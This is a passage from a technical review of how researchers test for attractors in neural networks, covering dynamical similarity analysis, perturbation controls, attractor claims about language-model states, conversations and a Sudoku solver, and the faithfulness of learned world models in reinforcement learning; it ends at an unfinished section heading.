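In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared internal and output distances in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, then fitted one curve to the average internal states for each answer and another to the average answer probabilities. The table shows how strongly two kinds of internal distance correlate with distance along the output curve.

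| Task | Along the internal curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues measured the internal curve with straight-line lengths over short sections rather than a pullback metric, so the agreement isn't true by definition. But the correlations of 0.999 are less surprising than they look, because for letters and ages both curves are open and pass through the same concepts in the same order. Distances along two such curves will correlate strongly whenever the spacing is fairly even.

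Researchers also use a pullback metric in the other direction, to measure how strongly a network's internal state responds to its inputs. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained a three-unit network to sort angles on a circle into two classes. After training, but not before, small changes in angle near the class boundaries produced especially large changes in the internal state. In a recurrent network that had to attend to one of two inputs, changes in the irrelevant input had less and less effect on the state as the decision approached.

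These metrics use straight-line lengths in the space of hidden units, so recoding the hidden state can change them. A metric pulled back from the network's latent space to its inputs depends on the latent coordinates, while one pulled back from its outputs does not. If an input has exactly zero effect on the hidden state, that effect remains zero under any smooth recoding with a smooth inverse. Pellegrino and Chadwick use such zeros to describe a network that settles on a line of fixed points. At the start, the input has not yet affected the state. By the end, the state no longer changes with time but still depends on the input.

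### Comparing networks by their dynamics

If two networks have unrelated coordinates, we can ask whether some recoding turns the dynamics of one into those of the other. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) does this approximately. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced it with the following procedure:

1. Record states from both networks at equal time intervals.
2. Join each state with several earlier ones to form a longer vector.
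3. Keep the r most important directions in these vectors, rescale them to equal variance, and fit a matrix A that predicts the next vector from the current one.
4. Find the rotation or reflection C that makes the two matrices most similar, and report the remaining difference:

d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another version gives an angle between 0 and π.

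The method relies on the Koopman operator, which describes how functions of the state change rather than how the state itself changes. It turns a function u(z) into u(f(z)). This operation is linear even when f is not, but representing it exactly usually takes infinitely many functions, so the matrix A is a finite approximation.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on networks whose dynamics they knew. They also ran Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of states to match another and so compares only their shapes.

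| Networks | What differed | DSA result |
|---|---|---|
| 240 networks trained on the three-bit memory task | architecture and activation function, but not the arrangement of attractors | distances close to 0 |
| Noisy networks with matched average paths | two attractors, a line attractor or a single stable point | a classifier separated the three types almost perfectly |
| Ring attractor under increasing distortion | shape only | distance between 0.05 and 0.12 |
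| Line attractor joined into a ring | whether the attractor had ends | distance near 0 until the ring was almost closed, then nearly π/2 |

Procrustes analysis separated the memory networks by architecture but couldn't separate the three types of noisy network, whose average paths were the same. Only the small deviations caused by noise showed how each network responded to disturbances. DSA can't detect an attractor if the recorded states contain no evidence of it.

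Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, found a smaller advantage for DSA on the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. They added different noise to two copies of the same path. As they reduced the noise in steps, the DSA distance changed by 0.017, compared with 0.039 for Procrustes analysis and 0.045 for another measure of shape. But DSA also gave the distance farthest from zero, even though the underlying path was the same.

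They also trained recurrent networks on a task made up of simpler subtasks. They expected a reference network trained on the full task to be most similar to networks pretrained on all the subtasks, less similar to those pretrained on some, and least similar to untrained networks. Of the three measures, only DSA gave this order, but it didn't distinguish degrees of partial overlap in training. Larger DSA distances were associated with larger differences in accuracy, but explained only 12% of the variance.

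### Recodings that DSA misses

DSA is not a reliable test for conjugacy, because it can miss a conjugacy or indicate one where none exists (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026, *Beyond DSA*). A recoding w = h(z) also transforms functions of the state, turning u(w) into u(h(z)). With suitable functions, this transformation is a rotation or reflection only if h preserves the measure used to compare the functions. If that measure is ordinary length, h must have a slope of 1 or −1 almost everywhere, and w = exp(z) does not meet this condition.

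One test used ten versions of a one-dimensional map, ranging from one with a single attractor to a chaotic one, and compared each with recoded copies of all ten. A measure that ignores the recoding should give the same pattern of distances as it gives for the originals. When DSA used a fixed set of functions, the correlation between the two patterns fell below 0.5 at strong distortions. Another test used delayed states, as in the original method. The DSA distance between a simple contracting map and its recoded copy, divided by √r, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. The method had kept different functions for each copy because their data differed, and no rotation could correct for this.

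DSA can also find a match where no conjugacy exists. For example, one system shifts infinite sequences built from two symbols by one place, and another does the same with three symbols. Their exact Koopman operators match after a suitable generalised rotation. But 2ⁿ sequences return to themselves after n steps in the first system and 3ⁿ in the second, so no conjugacy can pair up their states.

Godara and colleagues propose searching only for matrices that an actual recoding of the states could produce. In the fixed-function test, this method's correlation stayed close to 1, but they gave it a family of recodings that included the correct one. Researchers comparing two trained agents usually won't have such a family. The newer version of DSA in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) doesn't solve the problem either. It chooses r automatically and speeds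 up the search, but still looks for rotations or something close to them. The paper describes the method as insensitive to arbitrary coordinate choices, but these counterexamples show that the claim is too broad.

Other methods allow more flexible recodings but may ignore differences that matter. *DFORM* (2024) learns a curved recoding that aligns two vector fields. For pairs of 32-dimensional linear systems, its similarity score depended on how many eigenvalues had the same sign in both systems, falling from 0.98 when all did to −0.09 when none did. In continuous time, the sign determines whether a direction grows or shrinks, but not how quickly. A memory that fades in ten steps could therefore look almost the same as one that fades in 1,000, although only the slower one would help an agent that has to remember a door for 100 steps.

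Agents pose a further difficulty because their inputs depend on their actions. If two agents visit different places, ordinary DSA may measure a difference that comes from their observations. An extension, InputDSA, fits V′ = AV + Bs, where V is the network's state and s its input, and compares the internal dynamics and the effect of the input separately. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies it to recurrent networks in reinforcement-learning agents, where s contains the observation, the previous action and the previous reward. Even a close match wouldn't mean that the networks had learned the same connections, because different weights can produce similar dynamics (*Pixels over Symbols*, 2026). The paper also notes that networks with similar weights can behave differently when their inputs differ.

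## Telling attractors from clusters: controls, and claims about language models

A cluster is a region where states often lie, while an attractor is a region to which displaced states return. We can find a cluster without disturbing anything, but an undisturbed path usually can't show whether a region attracts, as with the noisy networks whose average paths matched.

The idealised two-room agent can produce clusters without attractors. Suppose it always takes the zero action, with 500 runs starting near one spot and 500 near another. Every point is a fixed point, so the states form the same two tight clusters at every later step. If we move one dot five pixels, it stays five pixels from where it was. By contrast, under the policy that halves the distance to a goal at each step, a dot moved five pixels from the goal is back within 0.7 pixels after three steps.

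### Seven controls

| Control | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Displace a state and watch whether it returns | mistaking a place where states start or linger for one that draws them in |
| Start from many different points | mistaking states that stay near their start for states that converge |
| Shuffle the time order | treating a property of the set of states as evidence about their movement |
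| Repeat on an untrained network | attributing to learning what the architecture or the inputs produce |
| Repeat across training seeds | generalising from one training run |
| Vary the tolerance, run length and number of clusters | reporting structure that a threshold created |
| Measure in the full space | reporting clusters or returns that exist only in a projection |

In the displacement test, we have to push the state only once. If the push continues, the system is following a different map, and the state may settle somewhere new. We also have to measure the distance to the region, not to the undisturbed path, because a state can return to a limit cycle at a different stage of the cycle, and two states on a chaotic attractor can move apart while both stay in the region.

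An untrained network can pass the displacement test too, as the untrained autoencoder with a single attractor shows.

Shuffling the order of the states helps only if the measure depends on that order. Suppose an agent's state spends half its time in each of two clusters, and 95% of steps stay within a cluster. Shuffling lowers that to about 50%, so the state lingers in each cluster longer than chance would predict. But slowly changing inputs could cause the lingering, and a state that lingers in a cluster may still not return to it after being pushed away.

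### Clusters in generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a stack of layers updates a vector called the residual stream, and the final vector gives the probabilities for the next token. The next final vector depends on all the earlier tokens and on which token the model samples, so one final vector doesn't determine the next. The whole text so far is a more complete state, but it grows with every token and can't return to an earlier value. An attractor in ordinary text generation can therefore exist only in some summary of the text or of the internal state.

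Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, propose that internal states move through a landscape with several attractor basins. In 1,080 runs with six models, four types of task and 40 combinations of sampling settings, they recorded the final-layer vector for each token of 100-token texts. These measurements track changes from one token to the next, not the layer-to-layer steps that their equations describe.

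To measure the basins, they grouped the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method, and computed the silhouette score. For each state, a is the average distance to the other states in its cluster and b is the average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all states. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters. The mean score over all runs was 0.517, and the runs usually had four clusters.

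A silhouette score of 0.517 can occur without attractors, or even clusters. Suppose a state moves along a straight line at constant speed for 100 steps. K-means always returns as many clusters as we ask for, and here it cuts the line into equal pieces. The score is 0.62 with two pieces and 0.55 with four, although the state never slows down or turns back. A line is simpler than a language model's path, but the example shows why comparing the score with zero isn't enough.

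Zhang and colleagues also report that the silhouette score was significantly higher than in a baseline with shuffled time order. But the score doesn't depend on time order, so shuffling the same states can't change it. Any consistent difference must come from something else, such as a change to the states themselves.

The other shuffling test used the average distance between consecutive vectors, which does depend on time order. According to the paper's text, shuffling reduced this measure's regression coefficient for log-perplexity (perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text) to almost zero. But the appendix table gives −0.96 before shuffling and −0.55 after, both statistically significant. The main regression gives +0.015 for the same relationship, so it's unclear what the control established.

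The clustering result holds up in some ways. Scores stayed well above zero across all 40 sampling settings in the test that mapped them, and the study covered several independently trained models. But nobody displaced a state, and the recorded paths started close together and then spread apart. This pattern could come from attractors, or from texts that begin with the same prompt and then turn to different subjects.

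### Pushing the state inside a language model

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moves the residual stream to other points on a plane of principal components, then follows it through the remaining layers. When the stream was moved at layer 7, 15 or 23, its path returned fairly reliably towards the undisturbed average. When it was moved at the start, its path often ended far from that average, and moving it at layer 31, the penultimate layer, had an even larger effect.

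This is evidence that the middle layers correct some disturbances, but it isn't evidence of an attractor in the strict sense, because each layer applies a different map and there are only a few dozen layers. A state displaced at layer 31 also has almost no layers left to recover in.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of deterministic chaos in the internal dynamics of language models, meaning that small differences between paths tend to grow. This counts against a general claim that these models cancel small disturbances, but it doesn't rule out attraction to a region, for the reason given above.

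*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) argues that correct and hallucinated answers have separate basins, and that the hallucination basin is much harder to leave. Intervening on the internal state at a single step corrupted correct runs in 87.5% of cases. At layer 20, corruption succeeded in 58% to 67% of cases at every step tested. Correction succeeded in at most 29.2% of cases, compared with a baseline of 10.4%.

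The asymmetry is large, but it could arise without a basin in the internal state. There are usually more wrong answers than right ones, so a disturbance is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. A wrong token also stays in the text, and every later token depends on it. To distinguish a basin from the effect of the wrong token, we could corrupt the state, put the correct token back into the text, and see whether the model still returns to the wrong answer.

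An exploratory forum report on Gemma 3 27B, an open language model, is useful because its "basins" failed the return test. The report recorded the state at layer 40 for 207 prompts and found five clusters, which partly matched the type of text, such as lists of facts or stories. It then replaced the state for one prompt with a blend of the states for two prompts. As the proportions changed, the output often switched abruptly from one kind of text to another.

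The test for attraction started from blends at the switching points and tracked the state for 40 tokens. The distances to all five cluster centres stayed level or grew, and the state moved towards a centre about as often as expected by chance. States from the middle of a cluster behaved the same way. The paper concludes that the starting position influences what the model writes, but that nothing pulls the state towards a cluster.

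The report's evidence for empty gaps between clusters is weaker. The report connects each prompt to its eight nearest neighbours and divides the shortest path through this graph by the straight-line distance. The ratio was 2.7 to 3 for pairs in different clusters and exactly 1 for pairs in the same cluster. But the ratio is always 1 when two prompts are direct neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, random points can all be about equally far apart, so a path with three connections would have a ratio of about 3 even without a gap.

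The abrupt switches don't prove the walls exist either. Tokens are discrete, so even a smooth change in the state eventually makes the text jump. One pair within a single cluster also switched. The authors warn that they tested one model with prompts they designed, that their projection method can create false clusters, and that the path lengths depend on the number of neighbours.

### Rival answers in a Sudoku solver

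The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM) is easier to test. It repeatedly applies the same network module to a latent state while the puzzle stays the same, so it iterates a map with constant input. The map is also deterministic, so the strict definitions apply.

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied an HRM trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus and altered copies of them. It solved 55% of the test puzzles. On some puzzles, its state lingered near a wrong answer for many steps and then suddenly moved to the right one. On others, it settled near a wrong answer and stayed there.

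For one puzzle of the lingering kind, they started the latent state at many points around the correct answer and the misleading one. States that started closer to the correct answer reached it in one or two steps. States that started closer to the misleading answer moved there first and stayed for varying lengths of time, sometimes until the run ended. A clear border separated the two groups of starting points.

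This is a direct basin test, and the best evidence for attraction among the studies in this section. It combines displacement with many starts, but the starts all lie on a plane of two principal components, and the detailed map covers only one puzzle. Ren and Liu write that the effect is ubiquitous in this class of puzzle, but they don't give a count. They also found that pushing the state in arbitrary directions usually made the model unstable, so the basins may be much narrower in directions outside the plane.

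The misleading point also can't be an attractor for every state that approached it, because some of those states later left. In a deterministic map with a constant input, a state that converges to an attractor never leaves. The states that left may have passed a ghost or a saddle, or come close to a true attractor without entering its basin. Longer runs and the eigenvalues at the misleading point would help tell these cases apart.

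Even the correct answer isn't always stable. When Ren and Liu gave the model puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Stability on the hard puzzles was therefore a poor guide to stability on easy ones. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the failures on easy puzzles, and accuracy on the hard test puzzles rose to 59.9%.

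Their final system reached 96.9% by also voting over versions of each puzzle with relabelled digits and over ten saved stages of training. This shows that the runs fail on different puzzles, but it adds little evidence about basins, because each relabelled puzzle is a new input and gives a new map.

### Convergence over six steps

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, classify reasoning models from much shorter paths. The models were trained with CODI and COCONUT, methods that teach a language model to do its intermediate reasoning in latent vectors instead of written words. They were built on GPT-2 small and took six latent steps for each of 8,792 school maths problems.

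The main stability measure is the logarithm of the ratio of each step's length to the previous step's length. A negative value means the steps are shrinking. CODI's values were mostly negative, while COCONUT's had a sharp positive peak at the third step. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI behaves as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system.

However, this measure compares steps within one path and doesn't test whether neighbouring paths converge. For the one-number map f, a state that starts at 0.2 takes steps of 0.048, 0.058, 0.069, 0.081 and 0.090. Each step is longer than the last, so the measure's values are all positive and the state would count as unstable, even though it is approaching the attractor at 1. Conversely, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on keep shrinking, so the state would count as stable, but if the steps all point the same way, it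 travels without limit.

In the standard CODI model, consecutive steps also mostly pointed in opposite directions, and the states formed two groups in several plots. These results fit movement back and forth between two regions at least as well as they fit convergence to a point.

Duraipandian and colleagues caution that shrinking steps don't have to lead to a correct answer. They don't test this separately, but COCONUT's average paths for correct and incorrect runs almost coincide in a plot of two principal components. Their discussion links shorter paths to correct answers in CODI, but their appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both CODI and COCONUT.

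They also added noise to the input and measured how far the latent states moved from the original run. Incorrect runs were more sensitive at the two lower noise levels. But the noise alters the input for the whole run, so this doesn't test whether the states return after a temporary disturbance. Adding noise to only the first latent vector would be a better test of attraction, though the five remaining steps may be too few to see convergence.

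### Attractors in texts and conversations

Other studies look for attractors in a model's output text, not in its internal states. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), a model paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on. Each version tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier, so the text alternated between two small groups of wordings. Only the latest version goes into the next round, so that text is the full state of the process, apart from random sampling.

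Changing the sampling settings, or alternating between prompts or models, disrupted the cycle only slightly. This is some evidence that the text returns to the cycle after being displaced, because another model's paraphrase can move it to a wording that the first model would not have produced. A cleaner test would replace the text once and then let the original model continue alone.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, also ran a paraphrasing loop, but found convergence instead of a two-step cycle. The results may differ because the papers used different measures. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles* used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, while Tacheny used embeddings, vectors from a separate network that represent a text's meaning. Two wordings of the same sentence can be far apart in edit distance but have almost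 identical embeddings.

Tacheny ran two loops for 50 rounds each, starting from the same sentence about music. In one, he prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning. In the other, he prompted it to summarize the sentence and then completely negate the main idea. The paraphrases stayed close together, but the negations didn't form a cluster at any of the three settings, so the prompt affected the outcome.

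Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of a cluster of consecutive texts. As the allowed spread rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3, the number of attractors in the paraphrasing loop fell from five to two to one. The number of attractors therefore depends on this threshold, although Tacheny takes the similar overall pattern as a sign of robustness.

A loop that copied its input would also pass this test. Every sentence would stay where it was, giving one perfectly tight cluster, even though there is no attractor. The task set by the paraphrasing prompt is close to copying. Running the loop from many different wordings of the same sentence would show whether they converge or stay near their starting points.

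*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studies 20-turn debates on 20 topics, some between two copies of the same model and others between different models. Ko and Geiping embedded each response as a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic. In debates between copies, the models' responses began in a shared region and moved over time towards a different region for each model. Ko and Geiping call these separate regions "attractor-like basins".

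They measured separation in all 384 dimensions, which avoids projection errors, but their score can't show what they take it to show. For model A's final responses, let W(A) be the average squared distance from their centre μ(A). The score is the average squared distance between A's responses and those of the closest other model B, divided by W(A). Expanding the squares gives

S = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖²/W(A)

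Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation, but the score can't be below 1. If two models had the same set of final responses, the score would be 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight are below 2. The last term of the formula would be a better measure, because it is zero when the centres coincide.

Other controls give better support. The regions still appeared when the models had no assigned side, and selected debates reached similar regions with three different random seeds. The pattern was also similar with another embedding. These results make it likely that each model has a typical way of ending a debate, but they don't show that a conversation would return to it after a disturbance.

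Debates between different models come closer to testing this, because the partner pushes the conversation away from its usual course. Ko and Geiping measure how far each model moves towards its partner's usual endpoint, with 0 for no movement and 1 for the whole distance. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Chance can account for part of these scores, because a model's usual endpoint varies from run to run, and the same random variation enters both the movement and the line along which they measure it. If the squared distance between two models' average endpoints is twice the run-to-run variance of each, the score would be about 0.25 even if neither model influenced the other.

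Measuring the same quantity between repeated debates with copies would give a proper baseline. The partners' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than in debates between copies, and this comparison doesn't have the same bias, so some influence is likely. But the partner stays for the whole debate, so any influence continues until the end. We could replace the partner halfway through with a copy of the model to test whether the conversation moves back.

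### The statistical sense of "attractor"

Researchers can argue that a looser meaning of "attractor" is good enough for prediction. Tacheny redefines attractors for finite runs, and Ko and Geiping use the term as an analogy for regions where runs repeatedly end. Someone who runs thousands of conversations between models can use knowledge of where those conversations usually end up, whether or not anything pulls them there. For example, models commented on the conversation itself more when talking to Claude Haiku than when talking to copies of themselves.

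In this sense, an attractor supports forecasts for similar models, prompts and starting points over a similar number of turns, but not forecasts about interventions. For example, if an operator interrupts a conversation that is heading somewhere harmful, the clusters alone can't show whether one interruption is enough to redirect it.

A claim about prediction also needs evidence that the measure improves on simpler ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, adding the clusters' silhouette score to the other measures in the regression raised the explained variance in log-perplexity only from 54.7% to 54.8%.

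The distance between consecutive vectors was more useful. Zhang and colleagues built a controller that makes sampling less random whenever this distance gets too large. In a test with 16 texts, it reduced perplexity from 48.5 to 14.6, but the texts also became less varied. Less random sampling tends to lower perplexity, so a fair comparison would use a constant setting with the same average randomness. Perplexity fell in four of five longer runs. The average drop across all five was 1.9, with a spread of 3.7, which Zhang and colleagues consider too variable for strong conclusions.

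## Whether the structure matches the environment and whether the agent uses it

Controls can show that a state returns to a region after a push, and that an untrained network has no such region. They can't show that the region corresponds to anything in the environment, or that the agent would act differently without it. To get from a measured shape to a claim about an agent's internal structure, we need five premises:

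1. The map under study is one that the agent runs.
2. Training produced the shape, rather than the architecture, the inputs or the analysis.
3. The shape survives recodings that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.
4. The shape corresponds to something in the environment.
5. The agent's behaviour depends on the shape.

Attractors of the round-trip map usually fail the first premise, because agents don't plan or act with that map. An attractor that also appears in networks with random weights fails the second. The number of attractors satisfies the third premise, but the speed at a single point does not.

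The last two premises, that the structure matches the environment and that the agent uses it, are independent. The cost basins far from the goal in LeWM match nothing in the two rooms, yet the agent gets stuck in them. A latent state can also contain an accurate map of the rooms without the policy using it.

### A definition of faithful dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turn the fourth premise into a definition. Let T(x, a) be the real state that follows x under action a. A world model is faithful if

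F(E(x), a) = E(T(x, a)) for every state x and action a

and if E never gives two real states the same latent state. The first condition, which they call equivariance, is the semiconjugacy from the section on Morse graphs, except that it has to hold for every action and not just for one policy. The encoder may use earlier images and actions, since a single image doesn't show velocity.

The second condition rules out the collapsed model, which satisfies the first one perfectly. But it also rules out some useful models. Ivashkov and colleagues' encoder fails it because the encoder discarded a dot that the agent couldn't control, although the agent may lose nothing by ignoring the dot. The second condition makes sense for Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who want a model that works for any task in the environment. The first condition matters more for a claim about one attractor.

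To measure equivariance, they encode the start of a recorded episode, apply F repeatedly with the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent state ẑ after H steps with the encoding z of what really happened. Their score, latent rollout consistency (LRC), simplifies to

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where the sums run over test episodes and z̄ is the average encoding at that step. A perfect model scores 100%. A model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

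Because LRC adds up squared errors over all latent coordinates, the coordinates that vary most dominate it. In the corridor with changing wallpaper, the two wallpaper coordinates each have a variance of 100, and the position coordinate has a variance of 1. A model that copies the wallpaper and always predicts the average position scores 99.5%, although it has learned nothing about how the agent moves. A low score can also be misleading if the errors are in coordinates that the agent doesn't need.

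A high LRC at a short horizon also doesn't guarantee that the model has the right attractors. Suppose the encoder changes nothing, the real system is f(z) + 0.1 and the model has learned f. With starts spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, the one-step LRC is 98.4%, yet the model has two attractors and the real system has one. At 100 steps, the score would be far below zero, because the real states have all gathered near 1.16 while about half of the predicted ones are near −1. A claim about attractors therefore needs an LRC measured over about as many steps as the states take to settle.

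### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, LeWM and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 has no decoder and learns a policy and estimates of future reward along with its world model. The three tasks were swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-link arm (Reacher). They trained some models on the simulator's true state (three to six numbers) and others on images, with four training runs for each combination. They evaluated the models on 1,000 episodes of 100 random actions each, to cover a wide range of states.

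The table shows some of the CartPole results. The models in the last two rows received a single image and the true velocities, but during the rollout test they received the velocities only at the start.

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
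| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With images, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as with the true state, although its 30-step predictions were hardly better than the average. LeWM earned far less reward even though its predictions were far better. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and reward estimates make up for its inaccurate rollouts. LeWM has neither and has to plan the whole swing, which takes more than 30 steps.

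According to the abstract, none of the models solves the task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. LeWM with the true state comes close to an exception, with an LRC of 99.9% and a reward of 757. However, it didn't have to infer the state from images, and a high average score doesn't prove that the condition holds everywhere.

Part of the gap between the models may come from their training data. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random policy as the test episodes, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task. Their rollouts may be more accurate in the states they usually visit. The training data can't explain the whole drop for TD-MPC2, because the version with the true state also learned from its own attempts and still scored 83.4% on the random episodes. Running the test on each agent's own paths would show how accurate its model is where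 the agent uses it.

The first of two problems with images was that velocities were harder to recover from the latent states than positions. A read-out network's error, as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled answers, was 0% to 7% for positions in most conditions and 3% to 22% for velocities. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities along with its usual three frames raised its 10-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%, but the same change had no effect on DreamerV3.

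To isolate the second problem, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with CartPole's five state numbers, scrambled by a fixed, invertible network. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layers of scrambling but not with two or three, even though the input contained the same information each time. Recoding observations before training can therefore change what the network learns, whereas recoding a trained agent's latent states is harmless if the rest of the network undoes it.

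In a further test, a planner used the true CartPole simulator instead of a learned model, with noise added to either the transitions or the encoder. With noisy transitions, LRC and reward fell together, while a probe still recovered the state perfectly. A probe can't detect this failure because it examines only one latent state at a time. With a noisy encoder and exact transitions, LRC collapsed but the reward could stay high.

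An agent can therefore do well without accurate long rollouts. An attractor that TD-MPC2's model took hundreds of steps to reach would be weak evidence about the environment, and probably about the agent's behaviour too.

### Comparing a world model with a memoriser

A model could also produce accurate rollouts by replaying stored episodes. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2 with a memoriser, which finds the recorded observation most similar to the current one, returns the observation that followed it, and repeats the process from that observation. They trained 35 models of the pendulum, with five runs in each of seven conditions that varied the length of the training rollouts, the number of latent coordinates and the noise added to the data.

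The observations were the pendulum's three state numbers, expanded to 32 by a fixed random network. A linear map with an offset, fitted on separate data, translated the latent states back into this space. Francisco and colleagues then measured the discrete Fréchet distance between the predicted and the real path. The usual illustration is a person and a dog who walk along the two paths without turning back, each at their own pace, and the distance is the shortest leash that will do. The score is

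FSS = 1 − Σ(Fréchet distance) / Σ(largest distance of the real path from its start)

An exact prediction scores 1, and predicting no movement always scores 0. The other competitors were an untrained network and a memoriser that searched a compressed version of the observations. Each trained model had to beat the best of the four. The table shows the average scores in the baseline condition and, for all seven conditions, how many trained models significantly beat the best competitor after correcting for multiple tests.

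| Steps | TD-MPC2 | Memoriser | Conditions with a significant advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 2 of 7 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 6 of 7 |
| 25 | −0.01 | −0.61 | 0 of 7 |

At 25 steps, the trained models still beat the memoriser on average in every condition, but in five of the seven conditions they did worse than predicting no movement.

For comparison, Francisco and colleagues also scored simulators with the wrong physical constants. In the most heavily altered simulators, the gravity coefficient could be wrong by a factor of up to 2.7. At ten steps, these scored about 0.59, close to the trained baseline's 0.58. Francisco and colleagues warn that equal scores don't mean the model has learned a corresponding share of the physics. The Fréchet distance also doesn't penalize some timing errors, and these can matter to an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

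The comparison may favour the trained network. The test episodes come from the replay buffer, the store of experience that TD-MPC2 trains on, so the network had probably been trained on them. The memoriser could search only a separate quarter of the buffer. A network that had memorised its training data could therefore have beaten the memoriser. Only a test on new episodes could show whether the models had learned general dynamics.

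The second part of the study tested responses to interventions. Francisco and colleagues found the latent directions most sensitive to the pendulum's state, replaced the latent state's component along them, and ran the model forward. They compared the resulting change Δŷ in the prediction with the change Δy in the simulator:

relative error ≈ ‖Δŷ − Δy‖ / ‖Δy‖

The error is 1 for a model that doesn't respond at all, and 1.41 for a response of the correct size but perpendicular to the true one. Across conditions, the average error was 0.84 to 1.05 after five steps, 1.29 to 1.61 after ten and 1.73 to 2.27 after 25. The condition without added noise had the lowest error at every horizon, although its paths were among the least accurate at five and ten steps. In this study, accurate paths did not go together with accurate responses.

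These errors count against the claim that the models had learned the pendulum's general law of motion. They are weaker evidence about familiar states, because the intervention test used only states with unusually high angular velocities, which were outside the training data. The paper acknowledges that the linear translation could also have missed dynamics that the latent space encodes nonlinearly.

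### Three explanations for an attractor

An attractor in a learned model may be a true feature of the environment. It may also come from training coverage, if the model's predictions drift towards states that were common in its data, as the rollouts in "Biased Dreams" appeared to do. Or it may come from some other prediction error, for example because the network is too small or because training rewarded only one-step accuracy. The pendulum shows how we could tell these apart. Its angular acceleration is

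−ω² sin θ − γθ̇ + κu

where θ is the angle from the hanging position, θ̇ is the angular velocity, u is the torque that the agent applies, and the other letters are constants. Without torque, friction brings the pendulum to rest hanging down, so that state is a real attractor. The upright position is a saddle. But an agent that has learned to balance the pendulum has mostly seen it upright, so its model might wrongly have an attractor there under zero torque.

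We can check whether the suspected attractor exists in the environment by placing the real pendulum near it, applying the same actions and encoding what happens. If the pendulum falls, the attractor is false. To test whether too few examples of falling caused the error, we can retrain the model with many more episodes of falling pendulums and change nothing else.

| Test | True feature | Training coverage | Other prediction error |
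|---|---|---|---|
| Run the real system with the same actions | it settles there too | it goes elsewhere | it goes elsewhere |
| Retrain with more data from the basin | the attractor stays | it disappears or moves | it usually stays |
| Enlarge the network or train on longer rollouts | the attractor stays | it usually stays | it may disappear |

We have to run the real system with the same policy or fixed action as the model. If the balancing policy is on, the upright position is a real attractor of the pendulum and policy together, not of the pendulum alone. The lifting theorem can in principle replace the first test, but its condition on the largest error is hard to meet.

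A single match could be a coincidence, so it helps to vary the action. Under a constant torque, the resting angle should satisfy sin θ = κu/ω², and there should be no resting angle if κu exceeds ω². If the model's attractor follows this curve across many torques, training data coverage is an unlikely explanation unless the data cluster along the same curve. Reacher can be used for another check, because without control its arm stays still in any pose where it starts at rest. A faithful model would therefore have a continuous set of fixed points under zero action. If every pose drifted towards the same one instead, that attractor would be an error in the model.

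Maps of prediction error can suggest where to look. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that errors in CartPole grew at high velocities for both kinds of input. The system changes fastest at those velocities, but such states may also be rare in the agents' training data, so we can't tell from the map alone whether the states are harder to predict or the agents saw too few of them.

### Information that can be read but isn't used

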